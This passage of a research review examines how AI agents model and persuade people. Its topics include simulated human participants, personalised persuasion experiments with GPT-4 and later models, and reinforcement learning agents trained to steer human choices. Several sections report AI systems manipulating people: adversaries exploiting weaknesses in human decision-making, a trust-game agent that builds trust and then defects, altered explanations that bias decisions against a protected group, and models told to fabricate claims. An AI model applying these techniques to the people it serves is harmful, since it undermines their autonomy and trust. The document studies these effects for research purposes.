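The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 gives too little weight to new evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to what they already had reason to believe. This β is unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality.

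Suppose the woman thinks the charity's wells have a 20 percent chance of lasting, or odds of 1 to 4. The study in the evidence letter would be six times as likely if the wells last as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, her odds become 6 to 4, or 60 percent. If her β is 0.5, she reaches only 38 percent, and if her α is 0.5 instead, she reaches 75 percent. An agent that knew these numbers could tell whether one good study would be enough to convince her.

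Cheng and colleagues tested the approach with transcripts of old trials at London's central criminal court. A prosecutor revealed evidence in three rounds, and a language model playing the court updated its belief that the defendant was guilty. By default, large models came fairly close to Bayes' rule, which people often break. They could also follow the other equations when the prompt described them, but small models couldn't. Training small models to follow the equations reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5 percent on parameter values they hadn't seen.

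The researchers also trained small models to persuade simulated courts. Training on courts that updated their beliefs in different ways produced 2.5 to 12 percent more belief change than training only on courts that followed Bayes' rule, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which the researchers hadn't trained. The listeners in these tests were all language models, though, so we don't know whether the training would help persuade a person. The agent would also have to find out the woman's α and β, and one email gives little evidence of either.

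### Whether larger models will help

Most of these tests used models well behind the best available in 2026. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulations improve as models get larger. They evaluated 85 models that shared a design and a source of training text but differed in training and in size, from 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

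The models did three kinds of task. They predicted how groups of people in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what participants chose in the experiments in Psych-101, and how Americans in a long-running study would answer in 2019 given their earlier answers. Researchers measure a model's error on such tasks by its loss, which is lower when the model assigned a higher probability to what people really did. The results fitted a simple law:

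log(loss) ≈ a − b × log(computing power)

If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by 11 percent. Over a hundredfold range, computing power explained 97 percent of the variation in loss on the psychology experiments, 88 percent on the long-running study and 85 percent on the values survey.

Ziems and colleagues then used 35 public models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how these improvements would affect accuracy. They expect most predictions of opinions and choices to improve quickly as models grow. Forecasts of people's later lives improve more slowly, as do predictions for populations that appear less often in English web text. Larger models were no better at matching some human biases, such as risk aversion, or at imitating how people apply what they learned about rewards in one task to a related one. Even after fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion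 parameters was not noticeably better at these tasks than one with 0.5 billion.

This gives the charity some reason to expect better simulations, but none of the three tasks measures how much a message changes what people do. A larger model could learn exactly how many people in each age group give to charity without learning much about how the two letters affect giving.

### Leaked results

A model can seem to predict an experiment's results when they were in its training text, especially if they were published. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Chen and colleagues that predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78 percent accuracy, but some of these outcomes may have been in the model's training text.

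The test on 70 experiments included studies that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high for these studies, so the presence of results in the training data can't explain most of GPT-4's success. Repeating the test with a newer model would be less convincing, because its training data could include the studies and articles about them.

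But even if a famous result is in a model's training data, the model may not reproduce it when simulating a participant. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 studies, including classics by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that are certainly covered in language models' training data. Ten models each simulated 6,588 participants under four kinds of instruction, ranging from no description of the participant to a full life story.

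One score measured the probability that the simulated and human data supported the same conclusion about an effect, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Even a perfect simulation would score less than 1 where the human evidence is uncertain, but these scores are still low. Another score compared effect sizes, with 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship. The best result was 0.29.

The effect of the instructions also varied with the type of study. When Gemini 3 Flash received full life stories, its agreement with studies of individual thinking rose from 0.50 to 0.67, but its agreement with studies of strategic games fell from 0.51 to 0.20. So the charity can't assume that a prompt that worked for one kind of letter will work for another.

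### Simulated people who are too alike

Simulated people often differ from one another less than real people do. Madden describes experiments in which language models answered factual questions as if they were ordinary participants. The models' answers clustered too tightly and were closer to the truth than real people's answers would be.

Giving each simulated person a more detailed description can make the problem worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart a model's internal representations of different people were, first with descriptions that gave only age and gender, then with education, decision style and background added. In one large model, the average distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions got longer.

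These distances don't directly measure what the simulated people do, but the predictions got worse too. In marketing tasks across several industries, accuracy was 61.8 percent with descriptions that gave only age and gender, but 50.7 percent with detailed customer profiles written by experts. Perhaps the model turns any long list of traits into a similar, rather stereotyped customer.

If all the simulated strangers are alike, the agent may still estimate a letter's average effect correctly, but it won't see that the two kinds of stranger prefer different letters. Statisticians call it an interaction when a letter's effect depends on who reads it. *The AI interviewer* also cites a project by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An agent has to predict interactions to fit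 its letters to their readers, so it would be relying on simulation where simulation is weaker.

### Exaggerated effects

In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 mostly predicted the direction of effects correctly but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to taz. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Both may do so partly because they predict how someone would react after reading the message carefully, while real participants skim.

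Too little variation can also exaggerate an effect. Researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. A 2-point difference is then an effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 10, but 0.4 if it is 5. Too little variation also makes trivial differences look statistically significant. Hullman and colleagues report that in Cui's project, simulations with language models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

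A simulation that doubles the effects of both letters still ranks them correctly, but it can mislead the charity about whether to send either one. Suppose a letter costs $1, the average gift is $50, and the simulation predicts that the letter will increase the chance of a gift by 3 percentage points. The charity would expect each letter to bring in an extra $1.50 on average. If the real effect is half as large, each letter brings in only 75 cents, and the charity loses an average of 25 cents per letter.

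If the exaggeration were always twofold, the agent could just halve its predictions. Since it varies, Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting simulations with real data from the study at hand, which they call statistical calibration. The charity would mail its letters to a random sample of strangers and simulate a much larger number. The corrected estimate of the average gift after a letter is

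average simulated gift + average of (real gift − simulated gift) in the mailed sample

If simulated gifts average $8 but are $3 too high in the mailed sample, the corrected estimate is $5. Doing this for both letters removes the simulation's bias from the comparison, as long as the sample is representative. The correction doesn't greatly reduce the number of real letters needed unless the simulation predicts individual gifts well. With a correlation of 0.3 between simulated and real gifts, even the best version of the method reduces that number by only about 9 percent, for example from 6,400 to about 5,800.

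Some researchers treat a model's predictions only as an aid. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated samples unreliable as replacements for people and mainly studies other ways to use the predictions.

### Messages unlike any before

Suppose the charity puts a sensor in every well and writes a letter with a link to data on how much water the village pumped that morning. The model's training data may describe thousands of fundraising letters, but perhaps none like this one. The model could treat the letter as evidence, because it contains data, or as a story, because the reader can follow one village. In the charity example, strangers respond in opposite ways to stories and evidence, so the prediction depends on how the model classifies the letter.

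The unpublished studies in the GPT-4 test were new to the model, but many of them may have resembled older ones. High accuracy on them shows that a model can predict the results of new experiments of familiar kinds. Madden thinks language models predict people by filling in gaps between cases in their training data, and warns that fine-tuned models in particular might fail badly in a new kind of situation.

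Some messages are also hard to simulate because much of their effect comes from the reader. Li and Ji found that their models were more accurate about messages on social norms than about exercises that required imagination, such as writing a letter from one's future self. They suggest that participants draw on experiences that aren't in the text. A letter about a family carrying water may affect the woman differently if she grew up in a house with a well, and neither her email nor the letter would give the model that information.

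### Where simulation beats human forecasters

Language models now match groups of human forecasters at predicting the relative sizes of effects in survey experiments. The working paper on GPT-4 reported that it equalled or surpassed human forecasters, while the published version reports only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled forecasts. This is still a strong result, because averaging many people's forecasts partly cancels out their individual errors, so the average usually beats most of the people in it. A model that matches the average forecast of 119 experts is therefore probably better than a typical expert. It can also forecast reactions to a hundred letters in an afternoon.

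It's unclear whether a model would also beat the campaign professionals, who did barely better than chance. The professionals had to compare messages about the same issue, while GPT-4's best results came from comparing effects across many different experiments. In the megastudies, where the comparison was more like the professionals' task, GPT-4 only did about as well as pooled experts. To settle the question, someone would have to give a model and the professionals the same messages and compare both sets of predictions with the real effects.

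Simulation has no clear advantage in predicting how much people's behaviour will change or how one person will react. The charity's fundraiser may also have information the model lacks, such as a local newspaper's recent report on a broken well. But if the agent has fifty drafts and can test only five, simulation is a reasonable way to choose the five, provided the charity then tests them on real strangers.

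## Whether knowing the target makes persuasion more effective

An agent can send one good letter to every stranger on its list or write a different letter for each. Tailoring requires a model of each reader, which is hard to build from one email, so it matters how much more persuasive tailoring would make the letters.

In the charity example, 70 percent of the strangers who email respond to stories and the rest to evidence. Sending everyone the story letter raises the share who give from 20 to 23.6 percent. If the agent knew which kind each person was, it could raise the share to 26 percent. If it has only their emails, and sends the evidence letter to people whose emails resemble the woman's and the story letter to everyone else, the share is 24 percent. Reading the emails therefore adds 0.4 points to the 3.6 gained by sending everyone the story letter.

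Even this example favours tailoring, because each letter puts off the readers it doesn't suit. If both letters worked about equally well on everyone, knowing the readers perfectly would add almost nothing.

### Giving the same system more or less information

To measure the gain in real people, researchers run the same AI system with and without personal information and randomly decide who gets which version. The gain is

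E[r | do(message written with the information)] − E[r | do(message written without it)]

Comparing a personalised AI with a human persuader doesn't measure this, because the AI might win simply by having better arguments.

A system given no personal information still has a general model of people from its training, and in a conversation it can learn about the person from what they say. The experiment therefore measures only what the extra information adds.

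### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used this design with 900 participants, who held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

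Compared with people who debated a human without access to their personal data, people who debated GPT-4 with access to it had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. For GPT-4 without the data, the increase was 22 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Human opponents seemed to do slightly worse with the data than without it, but this could be chance too. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, that the humans got no extra time to read the data and work out how to use it.

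The direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data gives a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, but the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the results, runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. The difference may therefore still be due to chance, even though one result is clearly above zero and the other isn't. The 2025 paper called the difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, and concluded that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed the error in *Author Correction* and now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

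For example, suppose 30 percent of people end up agreeing with GPT-4 when it has no personal data about them. The best estimate is that 39 percent would agree when it has the data, but the interval runs from 29 to 49 percent.

GPT-4's arguments were also very similar on measures such as length, emotional tone and analytical style whether or not it had the data. It could still have chosen different arguments for different people, which these measures wouldn't detect.

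### A small gain in a large experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to persuade them of it.

The researchers tried several kinds of personalisation. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and stated reasons for it. They trained other models on conversations that included this information and nine more facts, such as age and political party. They also used a separate model, with the same information, to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

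Without personal information, a conversation shifted opinions by an average of 8.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of using personal information added more than one point in any of the studies. Other changes to the system had larger effects.

| Change to the system | Added effect, in points |
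|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several drafts (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

These comparisons used different models and baselines, so the gains can't simply be added together.

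Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for making a model persuasive, and telling it to give facts worked best. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's own moral values, which is a kind of tailoring, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

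When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to give facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

### Competing with professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an AI instructed to provide information was more persuasive than people who persuade for a living, who might be expected to read their listeners better. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. It beat professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their work, by 5.9 points.

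The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so it's unclear from the experiment which of these changes mattered. However, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

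Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. But they chose their own strategies, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The AI's advantage held on all ten issues and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of listeners, which suggests the AI used arguments that work on most people.

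Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. More claims also make it more likely that the listener hears one that suits them. If this is why they persuade, an agent can make up for not knowing the listener by saying more. Suppose there are ten possible arguments and each person finds exactly one of them convincing. An agent with room for one argument succeeds 10 percent of the time if it has to guess, and always succeeds if it knows the person. With room for eight arguments, it succeeds 80 percent of the time by guessing.

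In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI gave people concrete facts about what a donation achieves, much as the charity's evidence letter did. But the researchers tested only this strategy, so a story might have worked just as well. In the Freedom from Hunger mailing, adding a paragraph of evidence made no difference overall. Perhaps evidence is more effective in a ten-minute conversation, where people can ask about it, or perhaps any reasonable strategy would have let the AI raise more money than the canvassers.

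### Why the results on personalisation differ

The results of the debates and the large experiment may not conflict. The debates had only 150 participants in each of the two GPT-4 groups. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, a comparison of two groups that size is typically off by about 2.9 points, nearly seven times the gain in the large experiment. A gain that small would raise the odds by only a few percent, an increase well within the interval from the debates.

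Personal data could also have helped more in the debates because GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. The models in the large experiment could present many arguments without having to predict which would work.

The researchers also assigned the debaters' sides at random, so what the debaters wrote was a poor guide to what they believed. In the large experiment, people discussed their own opinions, so a model without personal data could learn much of what it needed from the conversation. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

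Earlier experiments with single messages also had mixed results, according to the review by Salvi and colleagues. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 people's demographic and political details. Sandra Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than generic ones across several subjects and psychological profiles. Almog Simchon and colleagues made political adverts slightly more persuasive by rewriting them to suit people's personalities.

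In both the debates and the large experiment, the personal information came from participants' own answers. An agent that had to infer this information would make mistakes, especially about personality, and would probably gain less from it.

### Asking before arguing

An agent that knows nothing about someone can ask them questions. The charity's agent could ask strangers whether they would rather read a study or a family's story. If everyone chose the kind of letter that would move them, the agent could raise the share who give from 23.6 to 26 percent. Some people might find the question annoying and ignore the letter, but asking would still be worthwhile as long as fewer than 40 percent did so.

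If only 70 percent of the answers matched, the question would be useless. Of every 100 strangers, 21 evidence-minded people and 21 story-minded people would ask for evidence, so the agent would have no reason to send any of them a different letter.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested telling models to draw out the participant's views before arguing, an approach based on deep canvassing. This was less persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Conversations averaged only seven turns, so models that used some of them to draw out views may have had too few left to present facts.

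Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. This may be because the models adapted to what people said, or because a conversation can include more information.

### MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a game that tests whether persuaders find out what their target knows and wants before arguing. The target must choose one of three proposals, each affecting three things. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

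In one example about AI policy, the target initially prefers proposal C and the persuader wants A. If the persuader reveals that A would speed up development and that C would make language models less safe, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals the benefits of B, the target chooses B instead, so the persuader succeeds only by revealing some of this information and withholding the rest.

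The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in others it had to ask. People did significantly better than OpenAI's o1-preview in the games where they had to ask.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3. They then replaced the program with people role-playing assigned preferences, and finally with people who had their own preferences. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed in at most about 10 percent of games against the program.

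| Target | Human persuader, had to ask | Human persuader, could see | o3, had to ask | o3, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see what the target wanted and no better than chance when it had to ask. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates certain cues with certain reactions but doesn't reason about how someone's beliefs and wishes lead to a choice. They acknowledge that it might instead be bad at planning over several steps or keeping track of what it has learned.

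With human targets whose preferences it couldn't see, o3 asked an average of less than one question per game and still persuaded about half of them. Its messages to the role-players would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of games.

Some of o3's success with the role-players probably came from their cooperation. They could mention what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals seemed equally good, they may have gone along with the persuader, whereas the program always kept its first choice. The role-players almost never chose a worse option than the program would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose a better one, so o3's success doesn't mean that it tricked them into bad choices.

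In the final experiment, o3 seemed to benefit greatly from seeing the target's preferences, winning 17 of 18 games when it could see them and 10 of 23 when it couldn't. The gain was much larger than in the political conversations, perhaps because the preferences, unlike age or party, bore directly on the choice, and telling the target the wrong fact could backfire. But the sample was small, and the researchers had excluded more than half of the games because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. With looser exclusion rules, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

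OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and newer models may be better at planning their questions.

### Persuading without data on the target

In the large political experiment, models without personal information were about 95 percent as persuasive as models that had it. An agent that knows nothing about its target can therefore still be very persuasive, at least about politics and in a conversation long enough to present many facts. For the charity, this suggests working on one good letter before trying to guess each reader's character.

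Every model in these experiments had learned about people from human writing, so the results may not apply to an agent with no data on humans.

The MindGames program was an unusual target because an agent could have persuaded it without any knowledge of human psychology. The agent only needed to ask what information and preferences the program had, then work out which two facts would change its choice. Despite its knowledge of people, o3 couldn't do this reliably. An agent that knew little about people but planned better might do well against such a program and still fail with the woman, who may not know what would persuade her or may not want to say.

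### Long relationships, high stakes and wary targets

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations between strangers, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A chatbot that talks to someone every day could repeat its arguments, and it could use a record of that person's own reactions instead of their age or party. Personalisation might matter more in that setting, but these experiments didn't test it.

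The stakes were also low in the donation experiment, where participants were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus. People may be more careful with their savings or their vote.

There is a little evidence on deception. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the later experiments, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. These results concern false facts in political arguments, not an agent that pretends to be a friend, hides its goal or pressures someone as the guilt letter does.

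People who know that a system is trying to influence them might resist. In the debates, participants recognised GPT-4 about three quarters of the time, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. Salvi and colleagues caution that this belief may not have caused the change, since people might have guessed that a very good argument came from an AI. None of these experiments compared people who knew that the system was using their personal data with people who didn't.

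Even a little resistance would matter for the charity, because tailoring letters to strangers' emails raises the share who give only from 23.6 to 24 percent. If one reader in ten realised the agent had chosen the letter by analysing their email, and ignored the letter for that reason, the gain would be lost.

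## Training an agent to influence people by practising on a model of them

The charity's agent could also get better at influencing people by practising, but that takes many attempts, and strangers would stop reading long before the agent had tried thousands of letters on them. It can practise on a model of them instead.

Researchers first fit a model to recordings of how people behaved. A second system then learns to steer that model through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards.

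Finally, the researchers test the trained agent on real people. If nobody in the recordings was trying to influence anyone, this test shows whether an agent can work out how to influence people without having seen anyone try.

### Steering simple choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used this method on three simple tasks. They call the second system an adversary. They trained some adversaries for up to 900,000 steps, which would have been impractical with people.

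In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It aimed to make people prefer one target square, but it had to put exactly 25 rewards on each. The model of people was built from the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time. If they had responded only to the number of rewards on each square, they would have chosen it about half the time.

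The adversary did this by putting rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. Suppose someone has an 80 percent chance of choosing the preferred square in every round. If the adversary places 25 rewards on each square, this person will find about 20 on the preferred square and about 5 on the other.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary timed the rare shapes to cause mistakes. It got no information about how each person was doing, so it relied on what the model had learned from 770 other people. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order.

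The third task was a game about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make both players' total earnings equal. Both met their goals significantly better than a partner that paid back random shares. The first adversary built trust with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round.

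These models had an advantage over any model built from the charity's old mailing records. The trust game model was built from recordings of 232 people whose partner made random repayments, so the recordings were in effect a randomised experiment on how repayments change investments.

The adversaries also depended on an accurate model of how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the first task against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. When tested against the model fitted to people, this adversary got its preferred choice only 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the adversary trained on that model. The adversary therefore lost most of its influence when it was trained on a reasonable but wrong theory of human learning.

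A similar method works on decisions people make with an AI's advice. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) fitted models to records of how people used an AI's recommendations and explanations, then used the models to alter the explanations. Depending on the goal, the altered explanations improved people's decisions in most tasks, or made those decisions more biased against a protected group.

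### Influence that nobody had demonstrated

An agent can also learn from recordings without a separate model to practise on. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings and tries nothing itself until training ends. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) applied this method to a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup.

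Twenty of the recordings showed two people playing normally. In five more, one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then gave the agent new goals. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, it did so if it contained only tomatoes.

In the first kitchen, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that nobody in the recordings had influenced a partner this way. But some players had put down a plate after picking it up by mistake, and others had picked up a nearby plate.

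The agent could combine these pieces because it estimates the value of an action from the situation it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is the value of the best action available in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a partner with a plate nearby serves the soup half the time, for a reward of 10. That situation is then worth about 5 to the agent. If γ is 0.9, putting a plate near the partner is worth about 4.5, even if the player who did so in the recordings gained nothing from it.

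This reasoning could mislead the agent if people in the recordings picked up plates only because they had already decided to serve soup. So the researchers had ten people play with the agent. These teams scored higher than teams with agents that imitated all the recordings or only the best ones, and higher than teams with an agent that had practised with other programs and had no data on people. Scores also rose during the games, but this is weaker evidence of influence because any team would probably score less before its first soup was ready.

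In a second experiment, the agent estimated its partner's current strategy from the partner's recent moves. Tomato soups again earned double, and the agent learned to block the way to the onions until its partner went for tomatoes. This time, one player in each recorded pair had known about the bonus and had a reason to influence the other, so the agent had some examples to learn from. With human partners, it scored higher than agents that didn't estimate the partner's strategy.

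The researchers also paired every agent with a program that always picked up onions, to test whether the agent trained to influence people was just better at cooking. All the agents did about equally well with this program, so that agent's advantage seems to have come from changing what people did.

### From simulated conversations to real ones

Neither agent in the kitchen had to speak. Conversation is harder to practise because people can reply in many more ways. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, using a task much like the charity's. They started with 1,017 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children.

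Good persuasion was rare in the recordings, so a language model reviewed each conversation and suggested better things the persuader could have said. Another model, trained on the recordings, predicted how the conversation would then have continued. The agent learned from both the original conversations and the rewritten ones.

Simulated donors gave this agent an average of $0.85, compared with $0.40 for the best agent that had only received instructions. But when 15 real people talked to the agents, the averages were $0.57 and $0.51. Each agent had at most 45 conversations, and the gifts varied so much that chance would typically shift the difference by at least 13 cents, so the six-cent gain could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues say their approach greatly outperforms other agents with real people, but the donations don't show this. They also note that their agent was especially good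 with sceptics, and that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly, a larger share than among the real people.

An agent can even practise without any recordings of the task. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) gave a language model only a description of a task and had it invent people and conversations. A much smaller model then learned from these conversations to teach a concept or recommend holiday activities. Twelve real users rated their satisfaction with it 4.2 out of 5 for teaching and 4.1 for recommendations, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for GPT-3.5 with instructions.

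The invented people often revealed what they wanted before anyone asked, so the researchers had the language model revise the conversations to teach the agent to ask questions. Like the charity's agent, this one had no records of its task, though it still drew on a language model's knowledge of people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that compared two ways of simulating people. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after training on what real people had written to chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations, and these scores were the assistant's reward.

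The researchers then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and to choose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often people preferred each trained assistant to the original one. The other scores are out of 100. The "unfamiliar simulated user" is a model trained on a separate set of real conversations.

| Simulated user in training | Score with that user, before and after training | Score with an unfamiliar simulated user, before and after | Preferred by real people |
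|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 68.5 → 88.5 | 61.1 → 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 61.1 → 82.8 | 58.1% |

Practising with the first simulated user made the assistant look 20 points better in simulation but no better to people. Practising with the second produced a modest but real improvement. The assistants' job was to help people, not to persuade them. An agent trained to persuade must deal with people who disagree or lose interest, so an overly cooperative simulated user would probably mislead it even more.

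However, *CollabLLM* (2025) reports that practice in simulated conversations raised the satisfaction of 201 human judges by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. Suh and colleagues list it among the systems that practised with a language model playing the user, so this kind of practice doesn't always fail. CollabLLM may have succeeded partly because its training estimated how much each reply would contribute to the rest of the conversation, instead of giving the whole conversation one score.

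Newer papers use more elaborate simulated people. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user that learned from human conversations and also practised 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with this simulated user did better with nine unfamiliar ones than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains persuaders on simulated people whose beliefs are measured after every turn, and reports that this leads to better persuasion than rewarding only the final outcome.

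But success with unfamiliar simulated users doesn't guarantee success with people. In the table, the assistant that practised with the first simulated user also gained 12 points with an unfamiliar one, yet people didn't prefer it to the original assistant. The simulated conversations covered more kinds of task than the test with people did, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why practice sometimes fails to transfer

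Reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour earns a high reward from the model, which can include behaviour that works only because the model is wrong. If the charity's simulated donors are too polite to refuse a third request, the agent will learn to ask three times, and the woman who asked about the wells will stop replying.

Language models make this mistake easily. Hong and colleagues found that models without extra training gave overly agreeable replies, so they trained one of their simulated donors only on the least successful quarter of the recorded conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. Similarly, Suh and colleagues found that using larger models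 as the simulated user led to better assistants, as measured on a benchmark of real users' requests, only if the larger models had trained on real users' messages.

Practice can also lead the agent to try actions unlike any in the records. If every letter in the charity's records is one or two pages long, and two-page letters did better, a model might predict that a twenty-page letter would do better still, and nothing in the records would contradict this. The agent has no reason to keep to letters whose results the model predicts accurately, so if unusual letters get the highest predictions, it will choose those.

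These errors can build up over a conversation. When Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with the more realistic simulated user, the gap grew with each turn between an assistant that had practised with that user and one that hadn't. An unexpected reply puts the assistant in a situation it hasn't practised, where it is more likely to respond badly and make the next situation even less familiar.

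Researchers have some ways to reduce this problem. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their models small to make wild predictions about unfamiliar situations less likely. The *Overcooked* agents used a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the recordings. This makes an agent more cautious, but the agent may also overlook good actions that nobody tried. Researchers can also test the agent on people, add the results to the recordings and repeat the training, but then the agent no longer relies only on ordinary behaviour.

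In Dezfouli's first task, the adversary kept most of its influence when it was tested on real people. They made the choice it preferred 70 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the model, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over an even split. Some of the loss may have come from differences between the people who supplied the data and the people in the test. The task had only two options and the model was trained on many people's choices between them, so people had few ways to behave that the training data didn't cover.

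### Whether finding weaknesses takes millions of people

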